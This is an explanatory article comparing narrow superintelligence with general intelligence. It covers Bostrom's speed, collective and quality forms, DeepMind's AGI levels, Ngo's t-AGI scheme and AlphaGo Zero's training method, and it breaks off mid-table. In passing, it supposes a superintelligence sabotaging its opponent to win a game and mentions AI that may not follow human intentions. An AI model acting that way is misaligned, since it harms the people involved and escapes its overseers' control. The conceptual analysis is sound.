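# Narrow superintelligence as an alternative to artificial general intelligence

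## What narrow superintelligence means, and how it differs from general intelligence

Narrow superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best people in one or a few domains but not in most others. The standard example is a chess program that beats every grandmaster and can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. General superintelligence is a system far better than people at almost all of those tasks and, on stricter definitions, better than large groups of experts. Most writing on the subject assumes that AGI comes first and that general superintelligence develops from it. Alternatively, machines could far surpass people in a few domains, perhaps suddenly, while remaining unable to do much of what an ordinary adult does.

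The idea of superintelligence is older than the terms now used to discuss it. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, equates this with superintelligence. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" for all AI. In *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the White House told agencies to switch to the new term, which covers the same set of technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies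 to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

### Bostrom's definition, and the exception he allows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its usual meaning. His early essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book of the same name loosens this a little by comparing the intellect with humans rather than the best human brains, and by requiring it to far outdo them at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". The book's definition leaves open how anyone might build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious.

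Bostrom writes that the chess program Deep Fritz does not meet his definition of superintelligence because it is smart only within chess. He adds that some kinds of domain-specific superintelligence could be important, and says he will always name the domain when he means one of these. An "engineering superintelligence", for instance, would vastly outperform the best current human minds at engineering. Without such a label, "superintelligence" in his book means the general kind, and he mostly sets the narrow kind aside.

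Erler and Müller (2025) return to the category in *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to improve human thinking. Their examples are Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a later program with superhuman skill at chess, go and shogi. They call Deep Blue the narrower of the two. They also discuss a harder case, a proposed AI adviser on moral questions that would be better informed than any human expert. They argue that such a system need not be an AGI, though it would be superhuman at moral reasoning.

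That last example stretches the word "domain" somewhat. Chess has a fixed board and a short list of rules, while good moral advice, like good engineering, draws on knowledge of materials, institutions, people and what they want. A system with all this knowledge would already be partway to general intelligence. The term "narrow superintelligence" therefore covers systems of very different breadth, and successes in domains like chess do not establish claims about much broader ones.

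*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses "domain-specific superintelligence" in an entirely different sense, for a design in which a lightweight coordinating model splits up a request and sends the parts to small specialist models. This design differs from AGI in its attention to energy, delay and cost, its modular structure, and its use of computing close to the user, rather than in superhuman skill.

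### How far above people

The Arbital entry, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last updated in 2016, grades a system's performance within a single domain. A subhuman system does worse than most people. A par-human system does about as well as most people, better in some respects and worse in others. A weakly superhuman system beats everyone most of the time, and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats everyone by a significant margin. An optimal system performs as well as any system could.

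The optimal grade exists because people can already do some tasks perfectly. Two careful players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so even a superintelligence could not beat a careful child. Arbital therefore defines a full superintelligence as either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Narrow superintelligence, by contrast, is possible only in domains where the best people can be surpassed. One suggestion in the Arbital entry is that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. A chess engine lacks the breadth to do this, because it deals only with positions and moves.

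Researchers at Google DeepMind built a scale that also measures breadth. In *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system on performance, which is how it compares with people at a task, and on generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Above the lowest level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is judged only against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The scale has a narrow column for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general column for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper's examples of systems in each column date from September 2023, and Morris and colleagues call their placement approximate.

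| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the go program AlphaGo | None |
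| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's rating is the minimum level it meets on most tasks, though it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other things, which made them Emerging overall. Someone who reads only a general system's overall rating could miss that it has a superhuman skill.

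Percentiles also cannot show how far a system exceeds the best human. A program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that no human could draw against both outperform 100% of people, so both are at Level 5. The Arbital scale classifies the first as weakly superhuman and the second as strongly superhuman. Narrow superintelligence means being *far* better than the best people, so Level 5 in the narrow column is necessary but not sufficient for it.

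The breadth measure is even cruder because it has only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality, the highest of which is a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, presents their scheme as a criticism of the narrow-or-general split. The criticism is fair, because the split must either class AlphaZero, which plays three board games, and a hypothetical engineering superintelligence together as narrow, or count the engineering system as general.

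### DeepMind's stricter bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent AGI" of the table. It reserves ASI, artificial superintelligence, for a system that has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and also outperforms large collectives of human experts. The paper compares ASI with collectives because a single ASI might run as millions of copies at once, which makes one person a poor comparison.

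They illustrate this with a contest between an ASI and tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. The ASI must reliably outperform them and finish at least ten times faster. If we take 20,000 experts as the low end, the ASI must outdo 200,000 expert-years of work within one year.

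The 2010 date limits the technology people can use in the comparison. Without that limit, people could in principle match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and letting it do the task. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system counts as an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to what it can do. They kept the contest definition, partly because they thought the alternative might be much harder to meet.

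AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, does not qualify as an ASI, and neither does AlphaGo. Genewein and colleagues accept that both are superhuman, and exclude them because each is superhuman in a single domain. (On AlphaGo this goes further than the earlier table, which put it at Level 4, although Legg and Allan Dafoe signed both papers.) The theory behind the exclusion comes from a measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. In symbols,

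Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable task μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score on that task, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the task, so simpler tasks carry more weight. If an agent was perfect at one task and scored zero on all the others, its total would be that task's weight, and no further skill at the task could make up for its failure at the others.

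Genewein and colleagues take from the formula the idea that general intelligence lies on a continuum, so AGI and ASI can be regions of it without sharp borders. They do not use the formula literally. The class of all computable tasks is enormous, and most of these tasks interest no one, though they say the class could be restricted to tasks of current or future human interest.

Other definitions of superintelligence set different thresholds. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, defines it as a system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark says an AI or cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count". Both describe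 broad ability but differ on how far the system surpasses humans, which is some reason to treat breadth and level of ability separately.

### Four systems on two axes

AI systems can be compared by the breadth of tasks they perform and by how well they perform them relative to people. Stockfish plays only chess, at a standard no person can approach. AlphaFold is also narrow. It predicts protein structures, and Morris and colleagues place it above the world's top scientists at that task. Its advantage over people is harder to judge than Stockfish's, because biologists have usually established a protein's structure by laboratory experiment and not by reasoning from the sequence. The DeepMind contest instead compares a system with tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the laboratories of 2010. Those experts could work out many individual protein structures, but not millions of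 them. A narrow superintelligence should be compared with the best people at its task, and it can surpass them without outdoing a whole research field.

A median-human AGI can do a wide range of tasks, but by definition it does most of them no better than the median person. A general superintelligence also has this breadth and performs well above human level.

An AI system's ability varies from task to task, often so unevenly that its profile is called "jagged". Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects and lack only sufficient generality. In October 2026, NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* quoted Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, as saying that in mathematics AI models "are already in many ways superintelligent", though they can still fall short on common sense. Such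 a model can meet the definition of narrow superintelligence even though, unlike Stockfish, it is competent at a broad range of tasks, because it is superhuman at only some of them.

The chart also leaves out how a system gets its advantage. Bostrom divides this into speed, collective and quality forms, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book. And the chart treats people as the model of generality, whereas *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes humans as specialised themselves.

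### Three claims that often travel together

People who expect narrow superintelligence to matter often believe that superhuman skill in particular domains will come before general intelligence, that it will arrive in a short burst, and that it will be enough to change the world. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

Narrow superintelligence has already preceded AGI in some domains. In 2023, Morris and colleagues classed three narrow systems as superhuman, but no general system above Level 1. It is much less clear whether narrow superintelligence will also come first in broad domains such as engineering, or whether AGI will take long to follow. Erler and Müller mention the conjecture that AGI would follow soon, in which case a world with only narrow superintelligence might not last.

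The idea that machine intelligence would increase in a burst comes mainly from arguments about general systems. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom describes a "seed AI" that designs a smarter version of itself, which designs a smarter one again, until radical superintelligence appears within "weeks, hours". His argument concerns the step up from roughly human-level machine intelligence, and it does not apply to a program that becomes superb at predicting proteins but cannot improve its own design. In his 2014 book, he allows that the process could start with a narrower system, one below human level in most respects but with a particular talent for programming and AI research.

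Whether narrow skill is enough depends heavily on the skill. Erler and Müller think that a world with only domain-specific superintelligences could still see significant social disruption, as many human occupations lost their relevance. Turner singles out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the abilities to watch in a system that might not reliably follow human intentions. In chess, by contrast, machines passed the world champion long before anything like AGI existed, after decades of gradual improvement, and life outside chess went on much as before. Chess therefore supports the claim about order but counts against the other two. Those two could also hold when the claim about order fails, since a sudden superhuman talent for breaking into computer systems could do great damage even if it arrived years after AGI.

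## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A system can outperform people by thinking faster, by working in greater numbers, or by thinking better. Bostrom treats these as separate forms of superintelligence in the third chapter of his 2014 book and asks which tasks suit each one. He is writing about general systems, but much of what he says also applies to a system with a single skill.

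### Speed

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). His example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

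The outside world would seem almost frozen to a speed superintelligence. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. Bostrom therefore expects a speed superintelligence to prefer digital work, or to handle matter with tiny manipulators, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. Long-distance communication would also seem slow. Light is about a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a mind running a million times faster than ours, a signal crossing the globe would seem to take as long as the same trip by jet seems to a human passenger. Fast minds that needed to communicate often might therefore move into the same building.

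Speed suits long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. It stops helping when the task has to wait for something slow. Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* point out that a farmer who thought ten times faster would not get ten summers a year, and that researchers running a drug trial would still have to follow patients for years. Bostrom also mentions that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut over thousands of subjective years, and that if its memory were finite, it would eventually have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned.

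### Collective

A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any present individual or group across many very general domains. Firms, universities and countries are collective intelligences, but Bostrom thinks they fall far short of this standard, as would a world with 50% more people. The standard depends on the date, however. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the last ice ages, and Bostrom suggests that humanity today comes close to superintelligence by the standard of that time.

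He illustrates the form with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Einstein's calibre is born once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such scientists alive at once. Phil Goetz, in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, doubts that MegaEarth's scientists would achieve much more than ours do. Using four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. He blames organisation, because researchers in a field can absorb only so many papers. Other commenters reply that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Lists of great advances may also include a similar number from every period, however much people discovered, so Goetz's figures probably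 exaggerate the decline. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that discoveries would increase in proportion to the number of scientists.

Collectives do best on tasks whose parts people can work on and check separately. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle and running a chain of hamburger restaurants. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, adds that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. Large organisations are often slower than their members. For example, if someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company can contribute only procedures it worked out months earlier.

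### Quality

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom admits that the idea is murky, because nobody has experience of a mind much better than the best human ones. He therefore compares humans with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, yet these animals lack complex language and plan poorly. He argues that our lead over them comes at least partly from the design of the human brain, and not only from speed or numbers, since even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have language and tools. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

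The hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence than they look. *Superintelligence 5* points out, and Bostrom concedes in a note, that an isolated band inherits its language and tools from many earlier generations, so it too belongs to a large collective spread over time. His other comparison, with people who have congenital amusia, avoids this problem. They cannot recognise simple tunes, though the rest of their thinking is normal. Human talents must therefore depend partly on specialised circuitry, and there may be useful talents that no human brain has the circuits for.

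Quality matters most for problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can check a partial solution by itself. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*, and AISafety.info similarly doubts that ten thousand average physicists could produce general relativity. These are intuitions, though fairly persuasive ones. Quality adds little where people already perform almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or where the task only requires a large volume of work.

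### The advantages of digital hardware and software

Bostrom lists hardware and software advantages that could take a machine beyond the human range. The right-hand column below gives a rough sorting of them by form of superintelligence, which is not Bostrom's own.

| Advantage | People | Machines | Mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component speed | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz | Processors run at about 2 GHz | Speed |
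| Internal signals | Up to 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second | Speed |
| Number of components | Just under 100 billion neurons, limited by the skull | Can fill a warehouse or more | Quality |
| Working memory | Four or five items at once | Far larger | Quality |
| Reliability | Brains tire in hours and decline over decades | Processors do neither | All three |
| Copying | Children start without their parents' knowledge | Exact copies, skills included | Collective |
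| Shared goals | Members of a group want different things | Copies can share one goal | Collective |
| Shared memory | Years of teaching | Exchange of files | Collective |
| Editing | Experiments on a living brain are hard | Easy to try changes | Quality |
| New modules | Built-in support for vision and language | Could add support for engineering or programming | Quality |

Transistors can switch ten million times faster than neurons can fire, but each switch does much less than each firing. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, allows for this by assuming that a computer needs 1,000 switches in a row to reproduce one firing. Even then, a digital brain would think 10,000 times faster than a person. This figure is a physical limit, not a forecast, because it assumes enough hardware to simulate all the neurons at once.

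The benefit of a larger working memory is less certain. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* suggests that the mind may compare every item it holds with every other, or even try the items in every order. If it tries every order, five items give 120 possibilities and nine give 362,880, about 3,000 times as many. A machine would then need far more computing power for a modest gain in memory.

Genewein and colleagues give an updated list, and some of it describes systems that already exist. Language models can take in several books in seconds, the reading speed Bostrom imagined for an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed. Identical copies can also share what they learn by averaging their training changes, but watching another copy act does not always teach a system how to act. Genewein and colleagues also report N. Lawrence's argument that slow communication forces people to form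 deep, simplified models of the world to plan and explain themselves. A machine that can exchange data quickly may never need to form such models, so this hardware advantage could lower the quality of its thinking.

### One job done three ways

To see how speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ, suppose a mathematician has to check a 1,000-page proof. She reads ten pages a day, so reading takes 100 days. She also finds a gap, and needs another 50 days to think of an argument that closes it.

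| Who does the job | Reading | Closing the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematician | 100 days | 50 days | 150 days |
| The same mind at ten times the speed | 10 days | 5 days | 15 days |
| Ten copies at normal speed | 10 days | 5 to 50 days | 15 to 60 days |
| One better mind at normal speed | 100 days | 1 day | 101 days |

The table gives a range for ten copies because the time they need depends on how she finds the argument. If she finds it by luck, with the same small chance every day, ten copies need a tenth of the time on average. If she can find it only at the end of a 50-day chain of reasoning, ten copies take as long as one. The copies also need time to tell each other what they have read, which the table leaves out, because a definition on page 40 may matter on page 700.

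Now suppose she can't close the gap, however long she works. Neither the fast mind nor the ten copies ever finish. The better mind still takes 101 days, or less if it finds a two-page proof of the same theorem and skips the reading.

Researchers have made similar comparisons with language models. Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. A faster mind could write a longer chain in the same time, while several independent attempts followed by a vote make a simple collective. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared longer chains with voting on a puzzle about networks. The model sees a list of links between numbered points, which form two separate networks, and has to work out which of two targets is connected to a starting point.

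In the simplest version, each network is a single path, L links long. The proofs treat a chain of thought as a series of lookups, each revealing one point's neighbours. A solver can always succeed with L − 1 lookups, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer it is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. For a path of 100 links, those thresholds are 99 and 49 lookups. In a harder version, the path passes through d junctions, with a short and a long route from each one to the next. If each attempt is somewhat too short, the number of attempts needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with d. The lookup model is a simplification, but Mirtaheri and colleagues also found a large advantage for longer chains in a small model they trained themselves and in a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

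*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) adds a larger model to the comparison, which is something like adding quality. On tasks with many steps, voting among several answers from a Gemma 3 model improved its results only slightly, even though the answers together used as much text as a chain of thought. A larger model without a chain of thought was more reliable, and a chain of thought brought substantial gains.

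On mathematics tests, a collective of parallel attempts can outperform a single long one. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested small reasoning models with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens (word fragments). Parallel attempts brought about 22% more accuracy than prompting the model to keep extending one attempt, and about 47% more than holding one attempt to an exact length. Extending an attempt sometimes made the answers worse. A likely explanation is that a chain of ordinary length is enough for many of these questions, so further attempts mostly correct for bad luck. The network puzzle, however, requires a minimum length, and a shorter chain can't solve it by luck. Voting is a crude form of collective because it involves no division of labour, so teams of AI agents that share out the work may do better.

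### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building other systems. He does not rank speed, collective and quality superintelligence in a fixed order by direct reach, because much depends on how fast a given system is, how many minds it combines or how clever it is. In a vague sense, he considers quality superintelligence the most capable, since it could solve problems that the other two in practice could not.

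Bostrom argues that the three forms have equal indirect reach because each could in time create the others. For example, a speed superintelligence that could not solve a problem could spend subjective centuries on AI research, build a quality superintelligence, and give it the problem. Humanity has the same indirect reach if people can eventually build any form of superintelligence, although Bostrom expects an existing superintelligence to create another form much sooner than people would create the first.

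This is true only "in time", and the time could be very long. By the same reasoning, people in the last ice age had the indirect reach of a superintelligence because their descendants may build one, but this didn't help them. A system also needs resources. If a collective already uses all the computers it can get, it must shut down some of its members to free machines for experiments. Rivals may also stop it or succeed before it does. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* notes that Wal-Mart and South Korea both have far more general problem-solving power than any person, yet neither is likely to gain an unbeatable lead over its competitors soon. Direct reach is therefore the better guide to what a system can do by a given date. Genewein and colleagues likewise set limits on the experts in their contest that rule out building an ASI first.

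Bostrom's claim also depends on the system having broad abilities. A speed superintelligence can do AI research because, by definition, it can do everything a person can. AlphaFold running a million times faster would still only predict the structures of proteins. A narrow superintelligence therefore has almost no indirect reach of its own, unless its domain is AI research or something close to it, such as programming. People can use AlphaFold's predictions to build other things, but this depends on their own broader abilities.

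### Whether there are really three forms

The theory of computation gives a reason to think that quality superintelligence differs from human intelligence only in speed. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that follows fixed rules, and according to the Church–Turing thesis it can compute anything computable. A patient person with unlimited paper could carry out its steps by hand, and so could in principle run the program of any quality superintelligence and get the same answers more slowly.

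A person could in principle carry out a superintelligent program's steps by hand, but a billion steps at one per second would take 32 years. Bostrom argues that intelligence should be judged by what a system can do with finite memory and in reasonable time. He adds that a person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps but could not independently develop general relativity. Even unlimited time would not help people who did not have the program. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* imagines giving an extremely fast computer to a monkey, which knows that it wants bananas but has no idea what to run. Quality includes finding the right procedure, and a faster mind won't find it by searching in the wrong places.

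Speed and quality also seem to improve in different ways. Running a program 10% faster cuts the time for every task by about 10%, whereas a better method can suddenly make certain tasks much faster without affecting others.

The boundary between speed and quality superintelligence is hard to draw in actual software. Sorting a million items takes about a trillion steps with a method whose number of steps grows as n², and about 20 million with one whose number of steps grows as n log n. The second method is faster, but it took a better idea to find it. Speed can also improve quality, since a chess engine that can examine more positions before each move will find better moves. Bostrom concedes in a note that the distinction blurs for AI systems that do not imitate the brain, a category that includes most of the systems people build. The two forms are still useful for describing what a system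 can do, but a given advance in AI may belong to both.

The collective form faces a different objection, as *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a collective is simply a means of being faster or better. A single mind at ten times human speed can do the work of ten people in turn, without dividing the task or losing time to communication, and can finish a single step sooner than any of the ten could. A group has the advantage of varied knowledge and approaches, but one fast mind could also try different approaches at different times.

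In the table above, the fast mind does at least as well as the ten copies in every column. The collective form is still useful because adding computers is often easier than making one computer faster. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the growth of the past decade continued for another, effective computing power would rise ten-billion-fold, enough to run ten billion copies for every AI instance that can run today. The same growth would not make each copy ten billion times faster.

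Adding more and faster copies of a researcher can also speed up research much less than proportionally. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each running 50 times faster than a person. Together they do ten million times as much thinking as one such researcher at human speed. The post's best guess is that the company would make progress about 20 times faster than an ordinary leading AI company.

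### Narrow versions of each form

Each of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence can be narrow, because thinking faster, in greater numbers or better does not require breadth. His definitions do not make this plain. The speed form covers everything a human intellect can do, and the collective form covers "many very general domains", though his definition of the quality form mentions no domains.

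Pocket calculators already have superhuman speed in a narrow domain, doing the same sums as a human clerk many times faster. In a lecture at Gresham College, Yorick Wilks (2019) argued that speed alone is not enough for superintelligence, since fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody counts them as superintelligent. He is right about general superintelligence. For narrow superintelligence, calculators show how little superhuman speed may matter outside its domain.

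The search for security flaws in software suits a narrow collective. Copies of a program could search for different flaws at the same time and test each one separately, and they would need no skill outside software. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

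Bostrom's own evidence best supports narrow quality superintelligence. If a person can lack one talent and keep the rest, a machine might gain a single talent on its own. Bostrom says people have to rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition" in engineering, programming and business strategy, where a machine with dedicated support would have a big advantage. According to a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, Yudkowsky has proposed a "codic cortex" that would model the behaviour of program code as readily as our visual system models a scene. A system with this module would see errors in code that people find only by running it, but could still be hopeless at conversation.

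### Ngo's time-and-experts scheme

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) offers one way to quantify how far a system exceeds people, which Bostrom's definitions do not do. It defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert has time t for the job. A 1-second AGI recognises objects in pictures and answers trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI sits exams and writes short articles, and a 1-month AGI founds companies and writes large software applications. A 1-year AGI beats experts at basically everything, because people can almost always break longer projects into shorter ones.

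Ngo describes superhuman systems by number of people as well as time. A (t, n)-AGI outperforms any group of n people working together for time t. By superintelligence he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity working together for a year. With 20,000 experts as the low end, the DeepMind contest corresponds to (10 years, 20,000), or 200,000 years of human work, compared with 8 billion in Ngo's version.

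The two numbers are not interchangeable. A year has 525,600 minutes, so about half a million people working for one minute put in as much time as one person working for a year. In that minute they could sort a vast collection of photographs, but they could not write a novel. Increasing n makes the standard harder to meet on jobs that divide well, and increasing t makes it harder to meet on jobs that need one long line of thought.

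Ngo's scheme doesn't measure the AI's speed. It compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time, so a system that needs a month to beat an expert's hour still counts as a 1-hour AGI. Adding a third number, the time the system takes, would account for speed. A system that did a year of expert work in an hour would be 8,760 times faster by the clock. The DeepMind contest includes such a number, since the ASI must finish at least ten times faster than the experts. Quality is harder to fit into the scheme, because no values of t and n describe a system that can solve a problem no group of people could ever solve.

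Commenters on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* raise other difficulties. The scale may stop too early, since learning higher mathematics or surgery takes a person longer than a year. Tasks that take a person equally long can also differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. One commenter spent a month or two working out how a new type of lidar (a laser rangefinder) behaved, which required developing new concepts. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might take a person as long, but he expected AI to be able to do that far sooner. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, though he expected the gaps to be shorter than people would otherwise think.

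A single rating hides this unevenness. AISafety.info's *What is the t-AGI framework?* rated the systems of spring 2025 as one-minute AGI and close to one-hour AGI. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, a job that would take experts well over an hour. Giving each domain its own t and n would show these differences. Stockfish would have enormous values of both for chess, because it would probably beat any number of grandmasters who consulted for as long as they liked, but it would have no rating in other domains.

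## How a system becomes superhuman in one domain within a short time

Chess programs improved gradually for decades, but a few game-playing programs have gone from random moves to superhuman play within days. The two clearest cases are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017. DeepMind described both in detail, and developers have since applied much of the same method to language models.

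Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go programs had been stuck at around strong amateur level for years, and that specialists thought grandmaster play was at least another decade away. Then, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. That version, AlphaGo Lee, first learned by imitating human experts' moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no human games.

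### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a loop built around one neural network. The network takes a board position s and returns p, a list giving the probability of each possible move, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that forecasts whether the player to move will win. The network's weights are random at the start, so both outputs are initially useless.

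Before each move, the program improves on the network's proposals with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, which together take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network values that position, and the program uses the result to update its running average for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation picks the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

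U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the network's initial probability for the move. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and the sum is of these counts over all legal moves b. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. The constant c_puct sets the weight given to exploration. Q is therefore higher for moves that have turned out well, while U is higher for moves with a high initial probability or few visits.

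Suppose there are only two legal moves, c_puct is 1, and the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 91 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B nine times, with an average of 0.15. A scores 0.10 + 0.9 × 10/92, or about 0.20. B scores 0.15 + 0.1 × 10/10, which is 0.25. The next simulation tries B, even though the network gave A nine times the probability.

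If A ends up with 600 visits and B with 1,000, the search probabilities π are 0.375 and 0.625. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that its games cover a variety of positions. After that, it nearly always plays the most visited move. It plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is 1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others.

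The network then trains on these games. Training adjusts its weights a little at a time to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the forecast of the winner. If the network forecast 0.1 and the player won, this term adds 0.81. The middle term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p equals π. In the example, it is about 1.48, and would have been 0.66 if the network had given the search's probabilities. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001) that keeps the weights small so that the network does not memorise its games.

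After training, the network proposes better moves, so the next search starts from those and finds even better ones. Every 1,000 updates, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The best network generated the practice games in batches of 25,000. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improved the system only by a small amount. The first full run took three days and 4.9 million games, or about 200 batches at a rate of one every 22 minutes.

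### How strong the programs became, and how fast

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. By the usual formula, AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 4,000 against the 40-day program.

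Self-play produced a stronger Go program than training on human games. Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, much later than many subtler ideas.

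AlphaZero applied a more general version of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The program no longer relied on the symmetry of the Go board, and it updated a single network continuously instead of holding contests between old and new versions. It used 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, to generate games, and 16 second-generation TPUs to train each network.

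| Program and game | Overtook | Full training | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, smaller network | AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours | 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
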